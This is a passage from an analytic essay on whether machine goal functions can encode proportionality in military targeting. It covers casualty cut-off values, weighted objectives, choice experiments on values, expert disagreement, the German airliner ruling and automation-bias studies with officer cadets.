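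The cut-off was not meant to define what is lawful. The Joint Chiefs wrote that the method does not limit or increase a commander's obligations under the law of war. Injuring three patients to kill a junior fighter could be unlawful even though three is below the cut-off, and injuring six to prevent a massacre could be lawful even though six is above it. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, also rejects the charge that the cut-off was itself a war crime, citing what the statute of the International Criminal Court requires about a commander's state of mind.

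Sources differ on when these limits began. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (published online in January 2026), dates them to 2011 but also reports a threshold of 30 in the American war in Iraq that began in 2003. According to Defense Daily, American commanders began to set limits after October 2001, used a limit of 30 in Iraq in 2003, and had a formal term for them by 2011, so the practice seems to be older than the name. The value was still in the 2015 instruction, but the Pentagon removed it in 2018. Much of the early history relies on the memory of one officer, Peter Gersten, who later helped to command the campaign against Islamic State.

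Gersten traces the limits to 7 October 2001, when a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer in Florida objected to a strike because four unidentified people were around Omar, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and the crew lost him. Some months later, Gersten says, American commanders held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, mainly so that lawyers and other doubters would have to drop their objections to a strike within the limit. On this account, the number was meant to relieve commanders of pressure in the moment, much as TNO hopes a goal function would. Whether the lawyer was over-cautious depends on who the four people were, which he could not know.

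A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that the department dropped the value because it was not "effective or useful". The revised instruction is classified, so the full reasons are not public. One clue comes from Gersten, who recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for authority to exceed the limit. He says Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". The referral sounds like a formality, but the prospect of waking a general may have discouraged officers from asking when their case was weak.

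Others objected to the level of the number, which was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought this far stricter than the law and said it gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, defended low values, saying that they made commanders think about people on the ground and that there was strong evidence civilians fared better under them. Low values may also come with other signs of caution from senior leaders, so it is hard to know how much the number itself achieved.

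### How a limit can become a permission

Dorsey worries that these numbers anchor judgement, meaning that people tend to stay too close to the first figure they hear. An estimate of three injured patients looks alarming against a cut-off of 0 but modest against a cut-off of 20, though the patients and the target are the same. An officer given the higher cut-off may stop asking whether he could avoid the three injuries altogether, which the duty of precaution requires him to consider. This is plausible, but Dorsey does not report an experiment showing how far a cut-off shifts commanders' decisions.

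Reports from Gaza describe much higher limits. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, Israeli military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars, the newspaper said, officers could seldom risk ten or more. In April 2024 the magazine +972 had reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it complied with the law. Israel has not published the orders, so the figures come from journalists' interviews and documents they reviewed.

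If these reports are right, the Israeli limits worked in roughly the same way as the American ones. An officer could approve a strike without asking anyone more senior if the casualty estimate was below the limit. A limit of zero restrains him a good deal, but with a limit of 20 he could approve either strike beside the clinic himself. So the public cannot judge a machine just by knowing that it has a casualty limit. They also need to know the number, and whether the machine may fire whenever the estimate is lower or must still justify the strike.

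### Weighted goals

A weighted function also counts what an attack would gain. Suppose killing the enemy commander adds 50 points and each expected casualty in the clinic subtracts 10. The missile has a 90 per cent chance of killing him by day, but only 80 per cent at night because he may leave. The daytime strike, with six expected casualties, scores 0.9 × 50 − 10 × 6 = −15. The night-time strike, with three, scores 0.8 × 50 − 10 × 3 = 10. Holding fire scores 0, so the machine recommends waiting until night.

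| Version of the case (invented figures) | Prohibition on strikes near clinics | Limit of 5 casualties | Weighted goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day, 6 casualties expected | Hold fire | Refer to higher authority | −15: hold fire |
| At night, 3 casualties expected | Hold fire | Officer may decide | +10: strike |
| At night, junior fighter worth 10 points | Hold fire | Officer may decide | −22: hold fire |
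| At night, clinic evacuated | Hold fire | Officer may decide | +40: strike |

Of the three forms, only the weighted function distinguishes the commander from the junior fighter. The American limits drew this distinction crudely. Gersten says the limit was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Judging by the table, weights are the most sensible form.

However, the sensible answers depend on valuing the commander at 50 points. If the staff value him at less than 37.5, the machine recommends holding fire at night too. No sensor can measure this value, because it depends on whether a deputy would replace him within a week and on what he would otherwise have done. A legislator writing a function for every kind of operation cannot know this. If the staff have to supply the number during the mission, part of the hardest judgement has not been made in advance.

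The score may also omit indirect harm. Suppose the strike has a 25 per cent chance of closing the clinic, and eight more people in the district would die or fall seriously ill if it closed. Counting them adds two expected casualties, or 20 points of harm, and lowers the night-time score from 10 to −10. Designers can add a term for this harm once they think of it, but the American casualty estimate had none.

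It is also unclear how to translate "excessive" into numbers. The law does not explicitly require harm to be smaller than the advantage. If a lawyer takes excessive harm to mean harm worth more than twice the advantage, even the daytime strike is lawful, because its 60 points of harm are less than twice its 45 points of advantage. The treaty gives no multiple, so somebody would have to choose one.

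### The quantification fallacy

Dorsey's central objection is that military staffs commit a quantification fallacy, the mistake of thinking that measurable inputs and outputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Proportionality requires a commander to judge each case in good faith and in the light of everything relevant.
2. Numerical tools capture only what somebody has managed to measure.
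3. People who work with these tools come to neglect whatever the numbers leave out.
4. Relying on the tools therefore displaces the judgement that the law requires.

She traces the problem to the Vietnam War, when the US armed forces scored villages on enemy presence and government control. The scores looked scientific but were based on subjective reports and manipulated data, and they left out much of what was happening there.

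Dorsey's account of the law as it stands is well supported, since the ICRC's commentary leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement. But a judgement that must consider everything relevant may well include numbers. Few people would want an officer to approve the strike beside the clinic without asking how many patients were in it. *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* argues that proportionality thinking and military decision software suit each other because both build on cost-benefit analysis. If so, engineers did not simply impose quantification on the law.

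The claim about what numerical tools can capture is true of any particular model but harder to defend as a permanent limit. Dorsey writes that algorithmic systems will always lack the flexibility to handle the qualitative side of military decisions, partly because they process data deterministically. That seems too strong, since she also describes language models as probabilistic, and these can use facts that nobody turned into numbers beforehand. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments in military* (2023) reports a conclusion by the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock that is easier to defend, which is that these systems currently lack the capacity for the judgements that proportionality requires.

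The argument depends most on how people behave once they have a number, which is an empirical question. The Vietnamese villages are a good example of staffs trusting a bad measure, but they do not show that staffs without measures would have understood the villages better. Dorsey would let decision support inform commanders, and she wants pauses in the targeting process in which they have to reason for themselves. Her objection therefore applies mainly to a function that picks the target, and less to one that gives a commander a figure he is free to reject.

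### Can anyone codify moral judgement?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make a more general objection, which would apply even if the staff had excellent data. They argue, in outline:

1. Deciding rightly in difficult cases takes moral judgement, and no set of rules or formal procedure can fully capture it.
2. A machine can act only on rules or procedures that someone has formalised.
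3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, and it will sometimes decide wrongly even when it has the facts right.

They distinguish moral mistakes from empirical and practical ones. Mistaking the clinic for a warehouse is an empirical mistake, and missing the house is a practical one. A machine makes a moral mistake if it knows about the patients and hits the house accurately, but should have held fire for their sake. Machines may well make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers, but on this view that would not make them any better at moral judgement. (The three philosophers have a separate objection about acting for the right reasons, which does not depend on whether anyone can codify morality.)

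Purves and colleagues support the claim about judgement by pointing out that rival schools of ethics accept something like it. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that nobody can write rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Modern defenders of moral rules agree that it can take sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies. For instance, it is unclear whether a rule protecting "occupied" clinics covers a clinic whose only occupant is a night watchman. A programmer can add a rule for watchmen, but that rule will also need interpreting.

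This argument is persuasive about written rules, but the claim that machines can only follow formalised rules is less convincing now. Current AI systems learn from enormous numbers of examples, and nobody has written down the rules by which they recognise sarcasm or a tactless remark. If a trained system still counts as running a formal procedure, then it is no longer obvious that a formal procedure cannot capture judgement, since no person would have to write it down.

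A system that learned moral judgement from examples might handle the night watchman better than any written function, but it would not meet the TNO proposal's need for criteria that outsiders can read and a legislator can revise. Its values would be spread over billions of numerical settings that no legislator wrote or could easily check. The designers would have to give up some of the flexibility or some of the openness that was the proposal's main attraction.

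Duncan MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about codes. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require delegating the formulation, administration and enforcement of law to machines. His argument has some merit, because people generally want the law to be settled in advance and to apply to everyone alike. But the states that wrote Additional Protocol I had years to settle its wording and still left "feasible" and "excessive" for commanders to interpret. They may have thought no formula could replace these words, or they may have failed to agree on one.

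### Is a good approximation enough?

Supporters of goal functions can concede that no function captures moral judgement completely. Aliman and Kester call any machine-readable model of morality a temporary approximation. Supporters can still argue that the machine only has to do better than commanders, who also make mistakes. Purves and colleagues partly accept this. They think their objections give a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

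Comparing a commander with a machine requires weighing the harm their mistakes do as well as counting them. Suppose a panel with ample time and information reviews 100 decisions and disagrees with a commander in ten and with a machine in two. If each of the commander's mistakes kills one civilian and each of the machine's kills eight, the commander's mistakes kill ten people and the machine's kill 16. A function may fit ordinary cases closely and fail badly in rare ones, which are also the cases its designers are least likely to have tested. The comparison also assumes that the panel can agree on the right answer, but experts on proportionality often disagree.

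Red lines can protect people from the worst errors in the weights, but they don't make the weights more accurate. Brutzman and colleagues warn that a machine working from rewards may rank a mission goal above ethical behaviour, and the clinic case shows how. If an enthusiastic staff officer values the enemy commander at 1,000 points, the daytime strike has a positive score even if it injures all 24 people in the clinic (900 − 240 = 660). A red line at five expected casualties would forbid that strike whatever value the officer entered, which is an advantage of combining limits with weights, as TNO suggested. The night-time strike would still pass, however, and the judgement of whether it was right to injure three patients would depend on the weights.

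Supporters can also reply that commanders already use weights. An officer who accepts three injured patients to kill this man, but not six, has given their injuries a rough weight, whether or not he would describe it that way. That weight may change with his mood or the patients' nationality, and nobody can correct it because nobody has seen it, whereas people can at least criticize a weight that is written down.

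This is a good argument, provided somebody does the checking. Arkin and his colleagues designed a component that compares the damage a strike has caused with the earlier estimate and gradually restricts the robot's weapons if the results are worse than predicted. The Pentagon also had written casualty limits for more than a decade. But Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets in Iraq in 2003 and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the department reconcile its predicted civilian deaths with the actual ones. He said the predictions in 2003 had relied on old census figures.

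## Whose values would the machine carry?

A legislator who prefers written weights to hidden ones could get the numbers from experts in the law of war or from the public. In 2019 the TNO researchers planned to use choice experiments, and one of them, Leon Kester, has since helped run one about cars.

### Turning choices into weights

People often struggle to say how much one thing matters to them compared with another. In a discrete choice experiment, they instead choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few attributes, and researchers work out which weights on those attributes would best explain the choices.

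Take an invented example with two attributes, injured civilians and injured soldiers. Researchers often use a logit model, which assumes that the further one option's utility exceeds another's, the more people choose it:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(A)))

If both options have the same utility, half the participants choose A. If A is ahead by 1, about 73 per cent do.

In the first question, participants must accept either one injured civilian or one injured soldier, and 73 per cent accept the injured soldier. A civilian's injury therefore weighs 1 more than a soldier's. In the second question, the choice is between one injured civilian and two injured soldiers, and participants split evenly, so one civilian's injury weighs as much as two soldiers' injuries. Only a weight of 2 for a civilian's injury and 1 for a soldier's fits both results. The model can then predict answers to new questions,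 for instance that about 73 per cent would accept one injured civilian to spare three soldiers. Real answers never fit this neatly, so software searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Weights can fit the participants' answers and still be misleading. Suppose 50 per cent of the participants would protect the civilian however many soldiers it cost, 27 per cent would always protect the soldiers, and the other 23 per cent would protect the civilian at the cost of one soldier but not two. The group's answers to both questions would be unchanged, and the model would produce the same weights, although 77 per cent refuse to trade at all. A legislature that enacted the 2 to 1 ratio would represent hardly anyone.

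### A goal function for automated vehicles

The idea of giving cars an ethical goal function has supporters outside TNO. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023), for example, repeats a proposal to require self-driving systems to follow one. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) sets out to show that researchers can derive such a function from people's choices.

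The study used answers from 87 of the 89 people recruited on a Dutch university campus. Most were students, and four in five were between 18 and 24. Each participant read 24 dilemmas in which a vehicle could take either of two actions or do nothing. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, environmental damage, legality, and the victim's age and responsibility for the danger.

In a pilot study, physical harm had outweighed everything else, so Gros and colleagues never asked participants to choose between a minor injury and a severe one. Instead, they wrote a fixed rule that the vehicle takes the less harmful action if one would cause at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or a death. The weights matter only when both actions fall on the same side of that threshold. The researchers therefore set the function's most important value themselves, though they based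 it on the pilot. The rule makes sense on the road, but it would decide very few cases in war, where most attacks kill or maim somebody and nearly everything would depend on the weights.

Anyone can use the published weights to check what the function would do. Suppose the vehicle can either run a red light without distressing anyone or act legally and leave someone with severe trauma, and no one suffers more than a minor injury either way. If everything else is equal, the first action scores −0.99 + 0.02 = −0.97 and the second 0.02 − 1.99 = −1.97. The vehicle runs the red light, and few people would object.

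More strangely, the weights for severe harm favour killing a careless pedestrian over disabling a blameless one, if everything else is equal. A death scores −0.70 and a severe injury 0.45, though the positive score means only that an injury is better than a death. Harming someone who was fully responsible for the danger adds 0, and harming someone who bore no responsibility adds −1.89. Killing a pedestrian who ran into the road without looking therefore scores −0.70, while disabling one who was using a crossing scores 0.45 − 1.89 = −1.44.

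The margins of error are wide, so this may be due to chance. But a legislator would want to know about it before enacting the function, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find it because the weights are explicit.

The model correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of choices between the two actions, against 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement between participants was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues respond that moral disagreement is normal, and they present the function as the central tendency of a group of students. The study is fairly successful as a demonstration of the method, but it gives a legislator much less reason to adopt these particular weights.

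Age also influenced the participants' choices, though many of them doubted that it should. Gros and colleagues cite German law as an example of a legal ban on age-based preferences. A legislature would have to decide whether to enact the preferences people reveal in their choices or the ones they are prepared to defend.

A larger sample would narrow the margins of error but would not make people agree. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (2026) describes a choice experiment with 1,032 Korean respondents, but the experiment measured which vehicles they would accept. The Moral Machine, an online experiment summarised in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, collected millions of decisions about crashes. Across cultures, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences are too broad to provide the exact ratios that a goal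 function requires.

It is unclear whether anyone has built a comparable function for military force. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* lists the defence industry among the fields where such models matter, but *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026), which continues the Dutch work, still concerns vehicles.

### Who belongs to the society in the loop?

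In *Society-in-the-loop*, Rahwan (2017) adds a social contract to the idea of a human in the loop, so that society as a whole supplies the judgement a machine needs. In an explanation reposted as P2P Foundation's *Society in the Loop*, he compares this to the relationship between a government and its citizens. As an example of what people might negotiate or vote on, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) gives a feature that makes automated vehicles safer for pedestrians but more dangerous for passengers.

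Most people are both passengers and pedestrians at different times, so they have some reason to vote fairly. Even so, *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* notes that people's preferences tend to be more self-serving when the car is their own. In a war abroad, the voters' own relatives may be among the soldiers, while the villagers near the target have no vote. If a parliament asked its citizens how to weigh a refugee against a soldier, it might get a ratio well below the 10 to 6 of the earlier example, and the refugees could not object. The TNO researchers would include NGOs in the team that sets the values, which might help a little.

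Kester and Nadisha-Marie Aliman call their framework for writing goal functions "augmented utilitarianism". It is meant to describe the morality that a society already has, in a form that a machine can use. The name is confusing, because utilitarianism is a theory of what people ought to do, and Aliman and Kester insist that theirs is not. Since people are poor at predicting how they will feel about a future event, Aliman and Kester suggest letting them experience it in virtual reality before they assign it a value.

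They would then check an aggregated function against its effects on society over time, for instance on well-being or on satisfaction with AI systems. This could work for cars, because the people they hit belong to the society that fills in the questionnaires. But a government may learn very little from satisfaction at home about a village that its weapons destroyed. The framework allows a society to count foreigners fully but doesn't require it to. If citizens care little about the village, a function that accurately describes their morality will give the villagers a low weight. The law of war protects those villagers regardless of what voters think, so a military goal function would need limits that no survey could change.

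### How many deaths would experts allow?

Experts might be a better source of the machine's values. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested 289 academics in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the experiment in detail.

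No test can show whether a value judgement is true, so the researchers examined whether the judgements were reliable. They checked whether people agreed with each other, allowed more deaths for a more valuable target, and were swayed by irrelevant details.

Participants read about attacks on an enemy's main headquarters and on a fairly small air base. The researchers stipulated that no attack causing less harm would achieve the same advantage. Participants could allow no civilian deaths, almost any number, or a specific number that they named. The table gives the median for those who named a number, with the range of the middle half of their answers in brackets.

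| Target | Academics | Officers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main headquarters | 125 (50–500) | 50 (30–200) | 47.5 (10–100) |
| Small air base | 50 (15–100) | 50 (20–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Academics and officers understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than laypeople did, and on average both groups allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they did not agree on a number. A quarter of the academics would allow 500 deaths or more at the headquarters, and another quarter would allow 50 or fewer. The academics' mean was 2,027 because a few gave very large figures. Neither an academic's field nor an officer's combat experience made much difference to their answers.

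To test for bias, the researchers varied the order of the two attacks and whether they were set in the past or the future. They also told some participants that an attack would kill, or had killed, 30 civilians, to see whether that figure acted as an anchor. However, their main criterion was agreement, and the lack of it led them to doubt how well the principle protects civilians.

This variation gives supporters of a goal function a strong argument. If one officer allows 30 deaths and another 200, the lives of up to 170 people may depend on who is on duty. A fixed standard would at least treat similar cases alike. But the same variation leaves legislators with no agreed standard to adopt. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, says they had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted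 number of deaths, but the experts could not. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the institute, would therefore concentrate on how armies make decisions and how they investigate afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to the study, turns to virtue ethics instead.

Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Suppose two officers both accept one civilian death for every two lives that an attack saves. One thinks that destroying the headquarters would save 60 lives, so he allows 30 deaths. The other expects to save 400 and allows 200. They hold the same values, so resolving their disagreement takes better intelligence rather than legislation. A goal function would help by requiring them to state how many lives they expect to save separately from the weight they give civilian deaths. The experiment did not separate the two, so nobody can tell from it how much the experts' values differ.

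A legislature can also act without a consensus. Parliaments set speed limits although experts disagree about them, and a somewhat arbitrary limit is often better than none. For years, American officials likewise set casualty cut-off values without settling what "excessive" means. But a legislature needs the authority to choose, and in at least one case a court has ruled that it lacks that authority.

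### The hijacked airliner

In January 2005 Germany passed an Aviation Security Act in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in which a man threatened to crash a stolen light aircraft into a Frankfurt tower. The act allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six frequent flyers challenged the law, arguing that they might be aboard such an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the law void.

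One reason was that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in such an emergency. The other was human dignity. The Court held that the state would treat innocent passengers as mere objects if it shot down the aircraft, killing them as a means to save others. It called the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that they were doomed anyway, because a life has the same worth however little of it remains. The state may shoot down an unmanned aircraft, or one with only attackers on board.

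The Court also doubted that a minister could know enough to decide. A pilots' association had told it that fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside a suspicious aircraft, so the minister might give the order too early. Unlike the TNO researchers, who worried about over-cautious reactions, the association feared excessive ones.

A weighted function can hardly reproduce this ruling. Suppose that 100 passengers are on the aircraft and 1,000 people are in its path. Shooting it down kills 100 people, and holding fire kills 1,100. The passengers die either way, so the function recommends shooting however heavily it weights their lives. A function that also scores how people die could match the ruling here, but only if it counted a death from the state's own missile as more than 11 times worse than a death in the crash. With 20,000 people in the aircraft's path, it would have to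 count as more than 201 times worse. The function needs a red line to match the ruling for any number of people.

So the German legislature may not assign weights that authorise killing the people on board. Lepsius, writing in the German Law Journal, reads the judgment as a firm refusal to let the state weigh their lives against those on the ground. The Court left open how criminal law would treat someone who gave the order anyway. This is nearly the opposite of the TNO proposal, because no legislator can settle the choice beforehand, and whoever makes it may have to answer for it without a statute to protect them.

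The ruling does not forbid a military goal function, because the Court was expressly considering deployments outside a state of war. The law of war tolerates some civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend. The moral difference between the two cases is harder to explain. The minister does not want the passengers dead either. If killing them still treats them as mere objects, the same could be true of killing villagers near a lawful target. One answer may be that soldiers could not fight a lawful war if every foreseeable civilian death were forbidden. That explains why states accept such deaths, but it does not show that the villagers have less dignity than the passengers.

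The Court's principle of equal worth also restricts what the weights may express. The age weights from the Dutch experiment would presumably fail in Germany. A weight of 10 for a refugee and 6 for a soldier might be allowed if the legislature could argue that soldiers have a duty to bear more risk even though their lives are worth no less.

A legislature therefore has a reasonable claim to set the machine's prohibitions, and a better claim than a manufacturer to set the weights in its objective function. But the people most likely to be killed because of those weights did not elect the legislature, and it has less support from experts, voters or constitutional law for setting an exact ratio between lives than for setting any other part of the function.

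### Should the weights be public?

The TNO researchers want outsiders to be able to read the values, and the example of the two pedestrians shows why, but the enemy can read them too. Suppose a machine values destroying a rocket launcher at 40 points and subtracts 10 for each expected civilian casualty. An enemy who knows this can keep five villagers beside every launcher, and the machine will never fire. Aliman and Kester similarly warn that attackers could craft "ethical adversarial examples" to exploit a function that is too simple.

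Enemies already hide among civilians, however the other side's commanders judge proportionality. But commanders differ, as the experiment with officers showed, and an enemy can't be sure which one he is facing. Machines with the same objective function would all call off an attack at the same level of expected civilian harm, so an enemy who worked out that level for one machine would know it for the rest.

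Secrecy would help only for a while. If the machine attacks launchers with one, two or three civilians nearby and spares those with five or six, an observant enemy will soon work out the limit. This is in effect a choice experiment on the machine, and it needs far fewer responses than the one Gros and colleagues ran because the machine responds consistently. The designers could make its responses partly random, but then which villagers live would depend partly on chance.

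A government could publish the red lines and the general form of the function, show the exact weights only to judges and a parliamentary committee, and change those weights from time to time. This seems a reasonable compromise, though it gives up part of the openness that made the proposal attractive. A committee bound to secrecy may miss an absurd result that a suspicious NGO would have found quickly.

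### When allies' weights differ

Few countries fight alone, and those that fight together may not share the same values. At Kunduz, a German colonel gave the order and American pilots dropped the bombs. In *Unreliable Protection*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Gros and colleagues expect even the weights in automated cars' objectives to differ between countries.

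In the refugee example, a machine that gives each refugee casualty a weight of 10 recommends automatic fire, and one that uses a weight of 5 recommends manual fire. Two allies guarding the same compound could therefore receive opposite advice even if their machines used the same facts.

The allies might adopt the weights of whichever country protects civilians most. But a machine with a weight above 50 would cease fire, and the other country's soldiers would bear much of the extra risk. The allies could instead negotiate a common function, but this would probably be slow and would move the decision further from any one legislature. Or each country could keep its own weights. A coalition headquarters might then learn to pass any target that one country's machine rules out to an ally whose machine allows it, and the most permissive legislature would set the standard for the whole coalition.

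## What happens to human judgement when a machine supplies the answer?

Whichever legislature sets the weights, the officer using the machine will mostly see its recommendations. The fifth premise of the TNO argument, that the machine does not displace human judgement, is therefore partly a claim about psychology. The commander's power to veto or abort the machine's plan is a safeguard only if he still judges for himself after seeing it. If he approves whatever appears on the screen, nobody is judging the actual situation, because the people who wrote the objective function could only imagine it.

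### Five effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a machine classifies the people in a house as fighters, estimates that a strike would kill three civilians nearby, and recommends the strike to an officer. He could make mistakes, or simply change how he works, in several ways that people often fail to distinguish.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe two kinds of error it causes. An officer makes an error of commission if he orders a strike the machine recommends although he can see children's clothes on the washing line. He makes an error of omission if he overlooks a real threat because the machine did not flag it. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers must show that when the machine is wrong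 and people could have noticed, those using it make more mistakes than those who see the same evidence without it. Agreement with the machine is not enough to show bias, because people should often agree with a reliable machine.

The machine's figure could distort the officer's own estimate by anchoring it, an effect Dorsey feared from casualty cut-off values. He may doubt the machine's figure of three and raise it to five, when he would have said ten if he had counted for himself. Researchers could test this by showing officers the same house with different starting figures. A colleague's number can have the same effect, so anchoring does not require trust in machines.

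Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. An officer who lets a machine count the vehicles in a yard may be unable to say afterwards how many there were, which would be evidence of offloading. Offloading could still improve his decision if he used the time saved to study the people there.

The term "moral buffer" comes from the engineer Mary Cummings. Dobos and colleagues explain that people protect themselves from guilt or shame, often unconsciously, by letting a machine or the chain of command share the responsibility. To show that this does harm, researchers would have to find that people are less troubled by the same bad outcome when a machine recommended the action that led to it, and that they take less care as a result. If people felt less troubled but were just as careful, the machine would have given them the relief that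 the TNO researchers hoped for.

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to make moral judgements. Dobos and colleagues take this concern from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. An officer might check the machine's advice carefully in his first year and be unable to do so by his tenth. A single laboratory session cannot detect this decline. Researchers would have to test officers without the machine before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with officers who had kept deciding for themselves.

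### Cadets who ignored the labels

In 2024, researchers in Canberra tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the study. Each cadet played a gunner who operated a remote weapon from a shelter to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The rules allowed the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

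Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In every clip a stranger appeared and eventually produced an object, and the cadet either clicked to shoot or let the clip run. The object was a rifle or a camera in one setting and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips carried text labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers counted shooting an armed stranger or sparing an unarmed one as correct.

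The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. After the first round, with 54 cadets, the researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need help. They darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets and again found no significant effect.

The cadets' mistakes are more worrying than this null result. The researchers modelled the chance of a correct decision for each object. The table converts their figures into the chance that a cadet shoots when the label on the screen is wrong.

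| Object in the stranger's hand | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | 94% | 87% |
| Camera | 68% | 80% |
| Gun | 92% | 96% |
| Phone | 14% | 26% |

About two in three cadets would shoot a person holding a camera when the footage was clear, and four in five would when it was blurred. The researchers deliberately chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers come across unfamiliar objects. Cadets recognised the phone much more often than the camera.

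The cadets seem to have erred mostly by shooting people they should have spared, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that they tended to hesitate before pulling the trigger. They report that, with clear footage, the cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have shot. Half of the clips showed a weapon, so these rates would make the cadets right in about 82.5 per cent of all clips, but the reported total is 77.6 per cent. The figures make more sense if 96.1 per cent of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of the shots were correct. In that case the cadets fired in about 68 per cent of the clips, and nearly a third of their shots were at unarmed people. This reading also agrees with the modelled rates.

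The cadets appear to have made little use of a correct label that contradicted the mistake about the camera. They might have shot fewer unarmed people if they had trusted the correct labels more, whereas critics of decision support usually worry that people will trust a machine too much.

The second round was too small to show that labels have no effect. For a stranger with a rifle in blurred footage, the model predicts that 87 per cent of decisions would be correct with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. Perhaps any label, even a wrong one, drew the cadets' attention to the object. With only 27 cadets, the difference could also be due to chance.

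In the blurred round, 45 per cent of the cadets' answers about wrong labels described the labels' effect as negative, and 38 per cent of their answers about correct labels described it as positive. People may feel that a machine has influenced them even when their choices show little sign of it, so questionnaires are a doubtful way to measure automation bias.

### Advice about values

The Australian labels concerned facts, which the cadets could try to check by looking. An officer using a goal function also gets advice on how to weigh the lives at stake, which he cannot check by looking at the screen. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied this kind of advice in 2025 with 62 American military cadets, whose average age was 19.

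For three months the cadets worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre on tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then faced a dilemma about a war, with two extreme answers and three compromises between them. One extreme was to sacrifice all the soldiers and save all the civilians, which would result in about 6 million deaths. The other was to sacrifice all the civilians and save all the soldiers, which would result in about 4 million.

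After a cadet answered, the adviser recommended in writing that he minimise total deaths, and he answered again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet gave a final answer.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first piece of advice. The proportion was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41 cadets) or the human (10 of 21). Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first one, and only one finished with an answer that protected them less.

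A machine's advice can apparently move a moral judgement about as far as a person's can. But this is not evidence of automation bias, because the robot had no more influence than the human, and the dilemma had no agreed right answer by which to judge the cadets' errors. There was also no comparison group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking, which can suggest that the first answer was not good enough.

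Very few cadets wrote that they had just done as the adviser asked. Many who moved towards fewer total deaths gave the number of deaths as their reason. One cadet advised by the robot wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The advice may have drawn the cadets' attention to a consideration they then accepted as their own. Or they may have followed the advice first and justified it afterwards. Their written explanations cannot show which happened.

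In this experiment, the second recommendation undid most of the effect of the first. An officer with a single goal function would get advice from only one side, because the weights would favor that side every time. Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values together. In the refugee example, a screen could show the expected casualties among refugees and soldiers under each option, instead of only the totals of 9, 10.2 and 13, so that the officer could see the trade-off behind each total.

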